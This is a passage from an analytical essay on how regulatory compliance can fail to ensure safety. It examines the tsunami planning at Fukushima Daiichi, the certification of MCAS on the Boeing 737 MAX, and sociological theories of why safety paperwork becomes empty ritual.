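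The National Research Council's committee found the lack of urgency "puzzling", because TEPCO had moved quickly on other hazards. After an earthquake hit another of its plants in 2007, it gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire-fighting system that could also inject water into the reactors, both of which helped in 2011. The committee thought TEPCO could, without rebuilding the harbour, have sealed doorways, moved generators and batteries higher or put spare equipment uphill. It accepted that these steps might not have saved the plant, but thought they might have reduced the damage and given the operators more time.

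### Why the rules did not force action

TEPCO did all of its recalculations voluntarily and never formally submitted the results, so nobody at the regulator, NISA, examined why the estimate had nearly doubled in 2002. NISA knew about the new figure and considered the raised pumps sufficient. The licensed tsunami height was still 3.122 metres on the day of the accident.

Even if NISA had wanted to require more, it had no legal basis, according to the IAEA, to order a "backfit", which would bring an existing plant up to current requirements, on matters covered by the technical standards in the plant's original permit. It could only request a "backcheck", in which the operator compared its plant with new guidance. The Kemeny Commission had complained in 1979 that American regulators were reluctant to order backfits.

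The new guidance on tsunamis was also vague. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that wrote the guidelines, revised its guide on earthquakes and said that plants should withstand a tsunami that might strike "very scarcely" during their lives. It did not say how rare that was or how to calculate it. NISA asked operators to check their plants against the revised guide. By the end of 2010 it had received reports on three of the Fukushima Daiichi reactors, but none of the reports covered tsunamis, which were to be evaluated by 2016.

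Two other reviews could have caught the problem. Operators had to review each plant's safety every ten years, but the reviews did not cover the design or reassess external hazards, and operators did not have to send NISA the results. In 2010 Japan told other governments that its plants had "sufficient safety margin", so it had no established system for backfitting. On 7 February 2011 NISA approved another ten years of operation for Unit 1, after a review that covered the ageing of its components but not hazards from the sea.

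Officials treated the possibility of a severe accident in much the same way. In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission wrote that the safety of Japan's reactors was "sufficiently ensured by current safety regulations", and that operators should prepare for core damage "on a voluntary basis". The commission, which wrote the guidelines, was arguing that the reactors were safe enough because they complied with the rules. It supported this with risk calculations showing that Japanese reactors were about as unlikely to melt down as reactors elsewhere. The calculations covered equipment failures and human error inside the plant, but not earthquakes or tsunamis.

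TEPCO followed the Commission's advice and, between 1994 and 2002, added extra diesel generators and vents to relieve pressure in the containment vessels. But its emergency procedures relied on a reactor always having AC power from its own generators or a neighbouring reactor, and battery power for its instruments. The tsunami cut off both at once at Units 1, 2 and 4. In 2007, IAEA reviewers had suggested that NISA develop a systematic approach to accidents beyond the design basis, but NISA took no effective action. Japan made backfits compulsory only after 2011.

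### An outdated standard, or a failure to meet a better one?

On one of two readings of this history, the mistake was in the standard, and nearly everyone with authority in Japan shared it. TEPCO met the plant's outdated licence requirements and went beyond them, using a method that the whole Japanese industry accepted.

The Carnegie Endowment argues that TEPCO and NISA fell short of international standards, and that the accident was preventable. International guidance called for evidence from before written history, to capture events that might come once in 10,000 years, but TEPCO and NISA paid too little attention to the thousand-year tsunami deposits. The guidance also called for engineers to consider wave forces and debris, which the JSCE method ignored. TEPCO may not have fully followed the Japanese method either, because IAEA inspectors found that its calculation of how far the water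 would run up the site did not seem to account for the detailed plant layout. NISA neither commissioned nor reviewed any such calculation. The study points out that European plants strengthened their defences after a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France in 1999, and that Japanese operators knew this.

The Carnegie study, published a year after the accident, ties the 2008 simulations to the Jogan earthquake, but the 15.7-metre figure came from the government's trench assessment. The study also says that TEPCO appears not to have followed up with the JSCE, but the utilities requested a review in 2009. These corrections do not change much, because the review had not led to any protection by March 2011.

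The IAEA mostly supports Carnegie's view. It concluded that the Japanese approach was inconsistent with international standards, and that independent foreign reviewers would have recommended other methods if Japan had invited them to assess the site. However, IAEA standards do not bind its member states. The JSCE method also appears as an example of national practice in an annex to the IAEA's own 2012 guide on flood hazards, although the annex is not formally part of the guide. Carnegie says only that better practice "might" have predicted the scale of the disaster.

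The two readings are compatible because they refer to different standards. TEPCO largely met the Japanese standard but not the international one, and meeting the Japanese standard did not make the plant safe. Carnegie's argument therefore supports choosing better standards, but it does not show that compliance implies safety. An engineer who followed the Japanese method exactly would not have learned from it that a better standard existed.

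### Other plants on the same coast

Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant is about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi and was closer to the epicentre. Its original design tsunami, based on a survey of historical literature, was only 2 to 3 metres, slightly lower than Fukushima's. But Tohoku Electric built the main plant on ground 14.8 metres high, which was still above the later estimates of 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002.

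The 2011 tsunami was about 13 metres high at the Onagawa plant according to the National Research Council, and 13.8 according to the IAEA. It did not flood the main site, and all three reactors reached cold shutdown within half a day. The margin was thin, since the land near the plant sank by more than a metre in the earthquake. Water still got into one basement and disabled two emergency generators. The height of the site was not the only thing that protected the plant, which also kept one of its five outside power lines.

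Comparing the original permits would have given no reason to think Onagawa was the safer plant. It was safer because it stood on higher ground, which the design basis did not require. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had more obvious reasons for caution than TEPCO, because its coast had a record of big tsunamis and its V-shaped inlet amplifies waves. Onagawa shows that a better-protected plant was feasible at the time, but it is weaker evidence that TEPCO should have known to build one on a straight coast with no such record.

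A much smaller change helped Tokai Daini, a plant south of Fukushima. After Ibaraki Prefecture published higher tsunami estimates in 2007, the plant's owner built up the wall around the seawater pumps and began sealing the openings where pipes entered their pits. By March 2011 workers had sealed only one of the two pits. Water entered the other and knocked out a pump that cooled one emergency generator, but the other two generators kept working. The Carnegie Endowment judges that without the upgrades the plant would almost certainly have lost all three generators.

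### What the courts decided about foresight

Japanese courts have considered whether those in charge before 2011 could have foreseen such a tsunami and, if so, whether they should have acted. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable to evacuees. According to *News Watch*, the bulletin of the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, the ruling overturned high court decisions against the government in three of the four cases.

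A month later, by contrast, the Tokyo District Court held four former TEPCO executives liable for about 13.3 trillion yen and cleared a fifth. Shareholders had sued the five on the company's behalf. The case depended on whether senior management could have predicted a serious accident after a powerful tsunami, as Fortune (2022) reported. The shareholders argued that the executives should have heeded the research and taken steps such as putting an emergency power source on higher ground, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

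On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment. The court held that the experts' long-term predictions in the 2002 earthquake assessment were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025), and that the executives could not reasonably have foreseen the tsunami. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) attributes a prediction of 15.6 metres to the 2002 assessment, but TEPCO itself calculated that figure six years later. The difference matters because a general statement about a long trench is easier to put aside than a predicted wave height for one's own site.

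The judges were deciding whether four people should pay a ruinous sum for failing to act on uncertain science. An engineer needs far less certainty to seal a basement door, so the ruling is a poor guide to whether TEPCO knew enough to take cheap precautions.

Evacuees have continued to win money from TEPCO but not from the state. On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine of their lawsuits, leaving in place high court rulings that TEPCO must pay and the government need not, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. In August, 176 evacuees in Hokkaido settled with TEPCO, which apologised to them, and dropped their claims against the government, a decision that nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) links to the 2022 ruling. On 16 October 2026 the Sendai High Court ordered TEPCO to pay in a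 case involving residents of the Tsushima district, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). Such awards do not show that TEPCO should have foreseen the wave, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator compensate victims whether or not it was at fault.

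## How did the Boeing 737 MAX pass certification?

Unlike the tsunami standard at Fukushima Daiichi, which left out the hazard that mattered, the rules for certifying the Boeing 737 MAX covered the kind of failure that brought down two of the aircraft. Boeing's engineers analysed that failure and judged it tolerable because they assumed, as official guidance allowed, that pilots would correct it within seconds.

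The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

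### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position. Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

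MCAS was also meant to help the MAX meet the FAA's handling requirements. An international panel of regulators that the FAA convened after the crashes found that the plane risked failing them without such help (Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

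The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. A faulty sensor can continue to show a high angle even as the nose drops, so MCAS kept repeating its nose-down command.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, took part in both inquiries. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the flight recorder data. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew fully corrected all but the last few of these movements.

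The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the stabilizer motor with two cutout switches. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised the problem and told them what to do. The captain did not record the use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning. The episode shows that pilots could recover the aircraft, but it gives little reason to assume that any two pilots would do so immediately.

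### How the hazard got its class

Engineers assessing an aircraft's safety classify the effect of each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure must be. By the usual convention, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophe. Designers often meet the stricter limits with redundancy, for example by comparing two sensors and shutting a function off when they disagree.

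Boeing classed unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control. This classification assumed that the pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, pull the nose up, and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. That assumption made the failure seem mild enough not to require a second sensor.

Boeing used the higher "hazardous" class, which limits the failure to one in 10 million, for a rarer part of the aircraft's range of speeds and manoeuvres. It met the limit by multiplying the chance of the system failing by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its range at the time, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this non-standard because the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests,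 which its members thought was never meant for calculating failure rates.

The analysis also did not keep up with changes to the design. Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 it extended the function to low speeds, because flight tests had shown that the plane handled poorly near a stall. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman who led the review, described a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". Boeing's safety assessment covered the MCAS requirements only up to Revision C, which applied only to high speeds, but the FAA certified Revision E.

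Boeing left the assessment unchanged because it considered high speed the critical case. It also told the NTSB that pilots had tried the revised function in a simulator and found that the hazard class did not change. The review's members found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing also considered repeated activations no worse than a single one because it assumed the crew would restore the aircraft's balance each time.

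A separate Boeing analysis of angle-of-attack sensor failures covered only the worst combination, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore missed that one faulty sensor could now cause MCAS to move the tail.

### The four-second assumption

Boeing expected a pilot to respond to a false activation within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabilizer a little over one degree in that time, which a pilot could easily overcome. The first activation on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds.

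The assumed four-second pilot response time comes from the FAA's instructions to test pilots. A test pilot who triggers a fault on purpose knows what is coming, so the FAA instructs him to wait before correcting it, usually one second to represent recognising the fault and three to represent reacting. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the three seconds to guidance from the 1960s, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. Manufacturers then used the delay to predict how airline pilots would behave. They had to justify their recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

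The review's members found no study supporting the pilot response times assumed in the guidance, and several that contradicted them. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took much longer to respond, even when they expected the fault.

Boeing had its own evidence against the accepted pilot response time. The House committee's staff found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". They cite a Boeing document dated 30 March 2016, a year before certification. Boeing did not have to report this result to the FAA or airlines, and did not. Like TEPCO with its 15.7-metre wave estimate, Boeing had a worse figure on file than the one it used in the design.

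The simulator tests that supported the "major" class were also easier than the real event. Boeing made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the broken sensor. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to notice the stabilizer moving amid these alarms.

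The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for the impact" of multiple alerts. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB statement that the pilots on both flights had not responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA included having manufacturers reassess other airliners that relied on the same kind of assumption, and developing validated methods for predicting how pilots respond. A joint FAA-industry study had pointed out the lack of good methods in 2002.

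The Ethiopian crash also showed that recognising the fault was not enough if pilots did so late. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA had ordered an expanded runaway-stabilizer procedure for the MAX's flight manual. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, which turn off the stabilizer's motor, and the recorder data suggest that they used them. By then, however, the aircraft was badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column. With the motor off, pilots must turn the stabilizer by a handwheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed and imbalance increase. The data suggest that the crew switched the motor back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

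### "A compliant airplane"

In his covering letter to the FAA, Hart questioned a certification process based largely on compliance. As systems grow more complex, he wrote, rules are less likely to cover every scenario, and where they do not, "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". He also credited the process with an exemplary record of about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. He argued that the method might suit older aircraft better than highly automated ones.

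A manufacturer could comply with the rule for modified aircraft and still miss the hazard. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that updates an existing design must assess the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors affected MCAS, but they fell outside the assessment because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them. The review's members recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change".

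FAA staff worried that the many small differences between the 737 MAX and its predecessor might together require more pilot training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering cumulative effects and that the FAA's guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this argument in January 2016.

After an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records, the House committee's Democratic majority staff noted that Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification followed the rules. The staff wrote that if "a compliant airplane suffered from two deadly crashes in less than five months", the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". That inference is a little hasty, because a system that tolerates some risk will occasionally certify an aircraft that crashes. But two similar crashes so soon after the type entered service are much harder to attribute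 to bad luck.

### Did the MAX really comply?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's detailed findings make the word "compliant" doubtful. Its members agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which requirements applied to the MAX. They were less sure that the aircraft met all of those requirements:

- The aircraft's certificate listed a rule on designing cockpit equipment around human abilities as if it applied to the whole aircraft. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to it, and nobody assessed MCAS against it.
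- MCAS may have counted as a stall identification system. If so, its vulnerability to a single failure would not have met accepted FAA guidance.
- Boeing had chosen to follow an industry guideline for developing complex aircraft systems, and the reviewers found numerous instances where its process fell short of the guideline's objectives.
- Boeing's own design instructions told engineers to try to eliminate a hazard, or to add protective features and warnings, before relying on pilots. For MCAS they relied on pilots first.

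The FAA was also poorly placed to notice problems with MCAS. It had authorised about 1,500 people at Boeing to do certification work on its behalf, and 45 FAA staff, 24 of them engineers, oversaw them. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but later delegated that review to Boeing. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the certification work.

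The panel found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that descriptions of the system were scattered among documents and went to disconnected groups. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual in early 2016, so the FAA board that decided on training did not fully understand the system. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) said the panel had concluded that Boeing withheld key information, which is stronger than the panel's own language.

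The House committee's staff went further and described a "culture of concealment". They cited an email about a June 2013 meeting at which Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, to avoid extra certification and training requirements. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed with the plan. The FAA had also certified, as a standard feature, an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it knew that this alert did not work on most of the fleet.

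The MAX case was partly a failure to comply, and fuller disclosure might have been enough to change the design. The reviewers believed that if the FAA's technical staff had understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded further analysis, which would have revealed the danger. But stricter compliance would not necessarily have removed the four-second assumption, which came from the FAA's own guidance. Investigators mostly questioned the requirements and assumptions behind the software rather than its coding, where aviation's software standards have a good record.

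Boeing relied on that guidance in its defence to the NTSB. The company said it used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and that its simulator tests were meant to measure how pilots responded to a false activation, whatever the cause. The tests therefore left out the other alarms, but the cause mattered because the broken sensor also set off the alarms that distracted the crews.

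The FAA responded by requiring changes to the aircraft. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as its first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as its second, both of which it had accepted in 2017.

### The 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the crew. The FAA may no longer delegate the safety assessment of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds.

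The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the unit that certifies on the FAA's behalf, which made retaliation against its members less likely, but the panel thought managers could still punish them through pay and layoff rankings.

A month earlier, a panel covering an unused exit had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. Federal investigators concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not adequately trained and supervised its factory workers, and that FAA oversight had been ineffective. That accident came from an assembly error, so it is weak evidence of whether the FAA now scrutinises design assumptions more closely. The expert panel's report is also limited evidence, because the experts examined Boeing's organisation and culture and did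 not retest any particular aircraft's safety assessment.

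## Why does paperwork take the place of hazard analysis?

Sociologists, engineers and safety researchers have offered several explanations for why safety documents lose their substance. One ordinary form is enough to compare them.

Suppose a supervisor at the petrol depot must fill in a one-page hazard review before any unusual job. The form has boxes for what could go wrong, how likely that is, what will prevent it, and a signature. In the first year, a supervisor realises while filling in the form that welding beside a tank during a delivery could ignite petrol vapour, and moves the job to another day. Five years later, every job has its signed form, but nearly all the forms list the same four hazards, each rated "low". This happened without the supervisors becoming lazier or anyone lying.

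### Rules that become goals

In a 1940 essay reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials come to treat rules as ends in themselves, a process known as goal displacement. He argued that a large organisation needs its staff to behave predictably, so it instils a devotion to rules somewhat stronger than the work requires. Merton compared the surplus to the extra strength engineers design into a bridge. Promotion by seniority and a pension reward conformity. Officials gradually stop thinking about what the rules are for and apply them rigidly to cases the rule-makers never imagined.

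His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials ruled that Balchen could not yet become a citizen because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence.

At the depot, head office counts missing forms, and supervisors take pride in a complete file. If Merton is right, the form should still work for the routine jobs it was designed for and fail on a new kind of job, such as connecting the faster pipeline. Merton also thought that people rarely see the problem while they share the organisation's attitude to its rules, so the supervisors would seldom notice.

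Merton argued from illustrations, including a newspaper report about Balchen and unemployed men's complaints about clerks at a London employment exchange. His essay gives a plausible mechanism but doesn't show how often it operates, and it ends by calling for empirical studies. He was also writing about officials who deal with the public. An applicant can protest when an official misapplies a rule, but a badly reviewed job at the depot may attract no attention until there is a fire.

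### Paperwork for outsiders

Merton's officials would behave much the same if no outsider read their files, but the accounting scholar Michael Power put more weight on the readers in *The Audit Society* (1997). He described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s that spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Auditors cannot watch all this work, so they mostly check an organisation's own systems of control, and the organisation learns to produce work that is easy to check. Power called the result "rituals of verification".

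An auditor at the depot might check thirty forms for blank boxes. Writing "unknown" under likelihood would invite a question, so supervisors write "low". They may still discuss the real dangers over tea, but the auditor won't check those conversations.

Power offered a broad interpretation of a trend and did not measure how much audits displace substantive work. Maltby disputed the idea in *There is no such thing as audit society*, though she began by acknowledging the idea's extraordinary success. Auditing signatures may also do some good if supervisors would otherwise not fill in the form at all.

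In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined American plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear plant and surviving a nuclear war, all events that organisations have little experience of. He called these plans "fantasy documents". Planners made the unfamiliar event look manageable by likening it to a familiar one, such as an ordinary evacuation, and the plan then reassured the public that someone was in control. The depot's form might tell staff to evacuate and call the fire brigade if a fire engulfs every tank, although nobody knows whether either would help. Clarke's account explains why the form would be weakest on the rarest disasters, but does little to explain why supervisors stop thinking about welding. He also chose striking examples, and a plan that reassures the public may still contain useful instructions.

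Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to American civil rights laws, which banned discrimination at work without spelling out what they had to do. In a 1992 study of 346 organisations, she traced how employers created equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which showed that they were paying attention to the law whether or not they treated anyone more fairly. In a 2011 analysis of about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, she and her colleagues found that judges had increasingly deferred to these offices and policies, often without examining whether they worked.

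Suppose the law requires the depot to have a "suitable" hazard review, and a trade association circulates a template. Inspectors get used to the template, and eventually they treat a completed template as a suitable review. Edelman's account goes further than Power's here, because the regulator's own idea of compliance changes. Her evidence is the most systematic of the sociologists', but it concerns discrimination, and an explosion is harder to overlook than an unfair promotion. She accepted that symbolic measures sometimes lead to real change.

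### Experts who follow the rules

A form can also fail when people fill it in thoughtfully. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan worked through the archives and interviewed participants for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA managers had largely followed the safety rules, contrary to a common explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule.

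Engineers had seen hot gas damage the O-rings on earlier flights. They analysed the damage, judged it within a safe margin, and reported it through NASA's formal reviews. Damage once treated as an anomaly became normal, so the next, slightly worse case looked only slightly worse than normal. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. They could not back this up with the kind of numerical evidence NASA expected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

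*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a similar history behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after insulating foam from the fuel tank hit its wing. The original design did not allow the tank to shed debris, but it had shed debris since the first flight. Reviewers closed one foam incident after another, and marked one as an "accepted risk". Before the shuttle mission that preceded Columbia's last flight, a report put the chance of losing no foam from the same area at 99%. The report left out several known losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. Investigators later estimated a 10% chance of losing foam from that area.

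At the depot, the problem would begin when a vapour alarm sounds during a job. The supervisor stops work, finds nothing serious and records it. After ten such alarms, the entry reads "sounded briefly, as usual". Every form is accurate, and only someone who read five years of them in order would see how much less seriously staff had come to take the alarm.

Vaughan studied one organisation in depth, and she already knew the outcome. Organisations also get used to anomalies that are harmless, and studies of disasters leave those out. Thiokol's engineers had not simply become blind to the danger, since they objected to the launch the night before. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026) applies Vaughan's idea to Ajax, a British armoured vehicle programme, but that is also a single case.

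### Safety work that cannot find danger

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes "safety work" from the "safety of work", which organisations tend to merge. Safety work is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as meetings, audits and forms. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Because the safety of work is extremely difficult to measure, organisations rely on evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan regard safety work as mainly a performance, but not a pointless one, because an organisation that could not convince others it was doing enough could not operate.

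Because a customer wants to see it, the depot keeps a form that no longer helps anyone find problems, even if every supervisor thinks it useless.

Rae and Provan's model is theoretical, and the evidence for it is mostly observational. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) studied safety professionals at work and found that they concentrated on administrative, social and demonstrative tasks, often without being able to name an objective for what they were doing. Line managers' objectives took priority over the safety professionals' advice.

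In 2018, Rae and colleagues defined "safety clutter" as the build-up of procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer, as Lingard recounts in *What is safety clutter, really?* In the podcast episode *What is safety clutter*, Rae and Provan describe a 28-page instruction for spraying weeds on a concrete path with a biodegradable supermarket product. They also describe a site where workers had to create a hazard so that a manager could inspect how well they controlled it.

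More recent construction research, summarised in AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), sorts clutter by what is wrong with it. Some clutter reaches the wrong people or arrives at the wrong time, as when one crew sat through identical hazard information at three meetings on the same day for the same task. Some buries useful information. Other practices rest on false assumptions, such as treating a low overall injury rate as a reliable sign that serious injuries are unlikely. The examples come from people on site, who know which forms they ignore but are less able to judge whether a rarely useful check might one day prevent an accident. Counting clutter also does not show that it causes accidents.

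Rae and Alexander say an activity has "probative blindness" if it gives people more confidence in safety than its ability to reveal real problems justifies. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, for example, the crew tested whether a cement barrier was holding back oil and gas by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. If the pressure rose again, the barrier was leaking. It rose repeatedly, but the crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which surrounding fluid squeezed the pipe, and repeated the test on a smaller pipe. The pressure there stayed low, so they counted the test as passed, although the drill pipe was still at high pressure. The well blew out and 11 people died.

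The paper also covers the Columbia disaster, the 2013 battery failures on Boeing's 787 airliner, and four deaths in an Australian home insulation programme. For each accident, Rae and Alexander listed the safety activities that appeared in the official reports and supporting documents. They then removed activities that nobody had carried out, that had alerted people who failed to act, that were never meant to reveal anything, or that were unrelated to the accident. They classified the rest as cases of probative blindness.

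They found it in several forms. Sometimes the analysis missed the hazard. The battery's maker drove a nail through a cell, saw no fire spread, and concluded from that single documented test that a short circuit would stay in one cell. The safety assessment estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but two batteries failed within the first 52,000. At other times analysts blamed an unwelcome result on the test, managers scrutinised bad news more harshly than good news, or doubts were lost as the findings moved up the hierarchy. In the Australian programme, a series of risk workshops left the organisers less aware of dangers to installers than before.

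Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that encourage this. They include strong prior belief in safety, attention to compliance, a lack of skilled analysts, and having no time or money to fix any problems found. The last fits the depot. If the supervisor fills in the form when the welders and a hired crane are already at the gate, no answer on it is likely to stop the job.

They rightly call these conditions "cautious hypotheses", because they picked accidents in which mistaken beliefs already played a large part, accepted the investigators' causal claims, and had no comparison group of projects without accidents. Their practical criterion is also looser than their definition. They looked for activities that left beliefs unchanged, but a good test of a barrier that works would do that too. The important question is whether a bad result would have changed anyone's mind, which is hard to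 establish afterwards from documents.

### Arguing for a conclusion

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, could lead even a careful supervisor working alone to fill in a form without really analysing the hazards. In a 2011 article, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised safety cases because someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and find reasons to discount the rest. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

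At the depot, asking the supervisor to "confirm that the job is safe to proceed" prompts him to think of the controls already in place, whereas asking him "How could this job kill someone?" makes him think about vapour.

Engineers who favour safety cases take Leveson's criticism seriously, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice. But the evidence that people scrutinise unwelcome information more harshly comes from psychological experiments, and Rae and Alexander noted in 2017 that nobody had directly studied whether they do this with safety information. The criticism also applies to any document that has to end with approval, including an ordinary certificate.

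### Where the predictions differ

Several of these explanations could be true of the same depot, but they differ on when the form stops reflecting real hazard analysis and on what would help.

| Explanation | When the form becomes empty | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Goal displacement | Gradually, and mostly on unusual jobs | Reward supervisors who change or stop a job |
| Ritual auditing | When auditors begin to sample the forms | Auditors watch the job instead |
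| Fantasy documents | From the start, for rare disasters | Realistic drills |
| Symbolic compliance | When inspectors accept the template as enough | Inspectors test whether reviews find hazards |
| Normalisation of deviance | Gradually, as old entries justify new ones | An outsider reads years of forms in order |
| Safety work | When the form's main use is to satisfy others | Drop forms that do nothing else |
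| Probative blindness | When nobody could act on a bad answer | Hold the review while plans can still change |
| Confirmation bias | From the start, even with a careful supervisor | Ask how the job could hurt someone |

The depot's first year is evidence against confirmation bias as the whole explanation, because the same form with the same wording worked then. A gradual process fits better, though five years of identical forms would not show which one. A company with forty depots could test this by suspending audits at half of them, rewording the form at half of each group, and planting the same harmless but recognisable fault at every site. If auditing is the cause, supervisors at the unaudited depots should catch the fault more often, or stop using the form. If confirmation bias is the cause, the wording should matter whether or not an auditor is coming.

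None of the studies above makes a comparison like this. Rae and Alexander came closest, by separating people who never saw a danger from people who saw it and did nothing. They could not separate the causes, because each accident had several. In the battery maker's case, any of three causes might have been enough: it had over 14,000 similar cells in service without this kind of failure, it was demonstrating compliance with numerical targets, and it knew little about aircraft.

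In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argued that their field was stagnating for lack of empirical progress and that researchers should study work instead of accidents. They proposed studying safety activities in ordinary operations, where researchers can change the method and see whether the results alter anyone's decisions. At a depot, for example, researchers could start by counting how many hazard reviews led someone to change the job.

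## Do audits and certificates show whether a site or product is safe?

Two of the deadliest industrial disasters of the 2010s happened at sites that private auditors had approved weeks or months earlier. Outside auditors should be able to catch paperwork that doesn't match actual conditions, because they can walk round a site and compare it with its records.

### The Ali Enterprises factory

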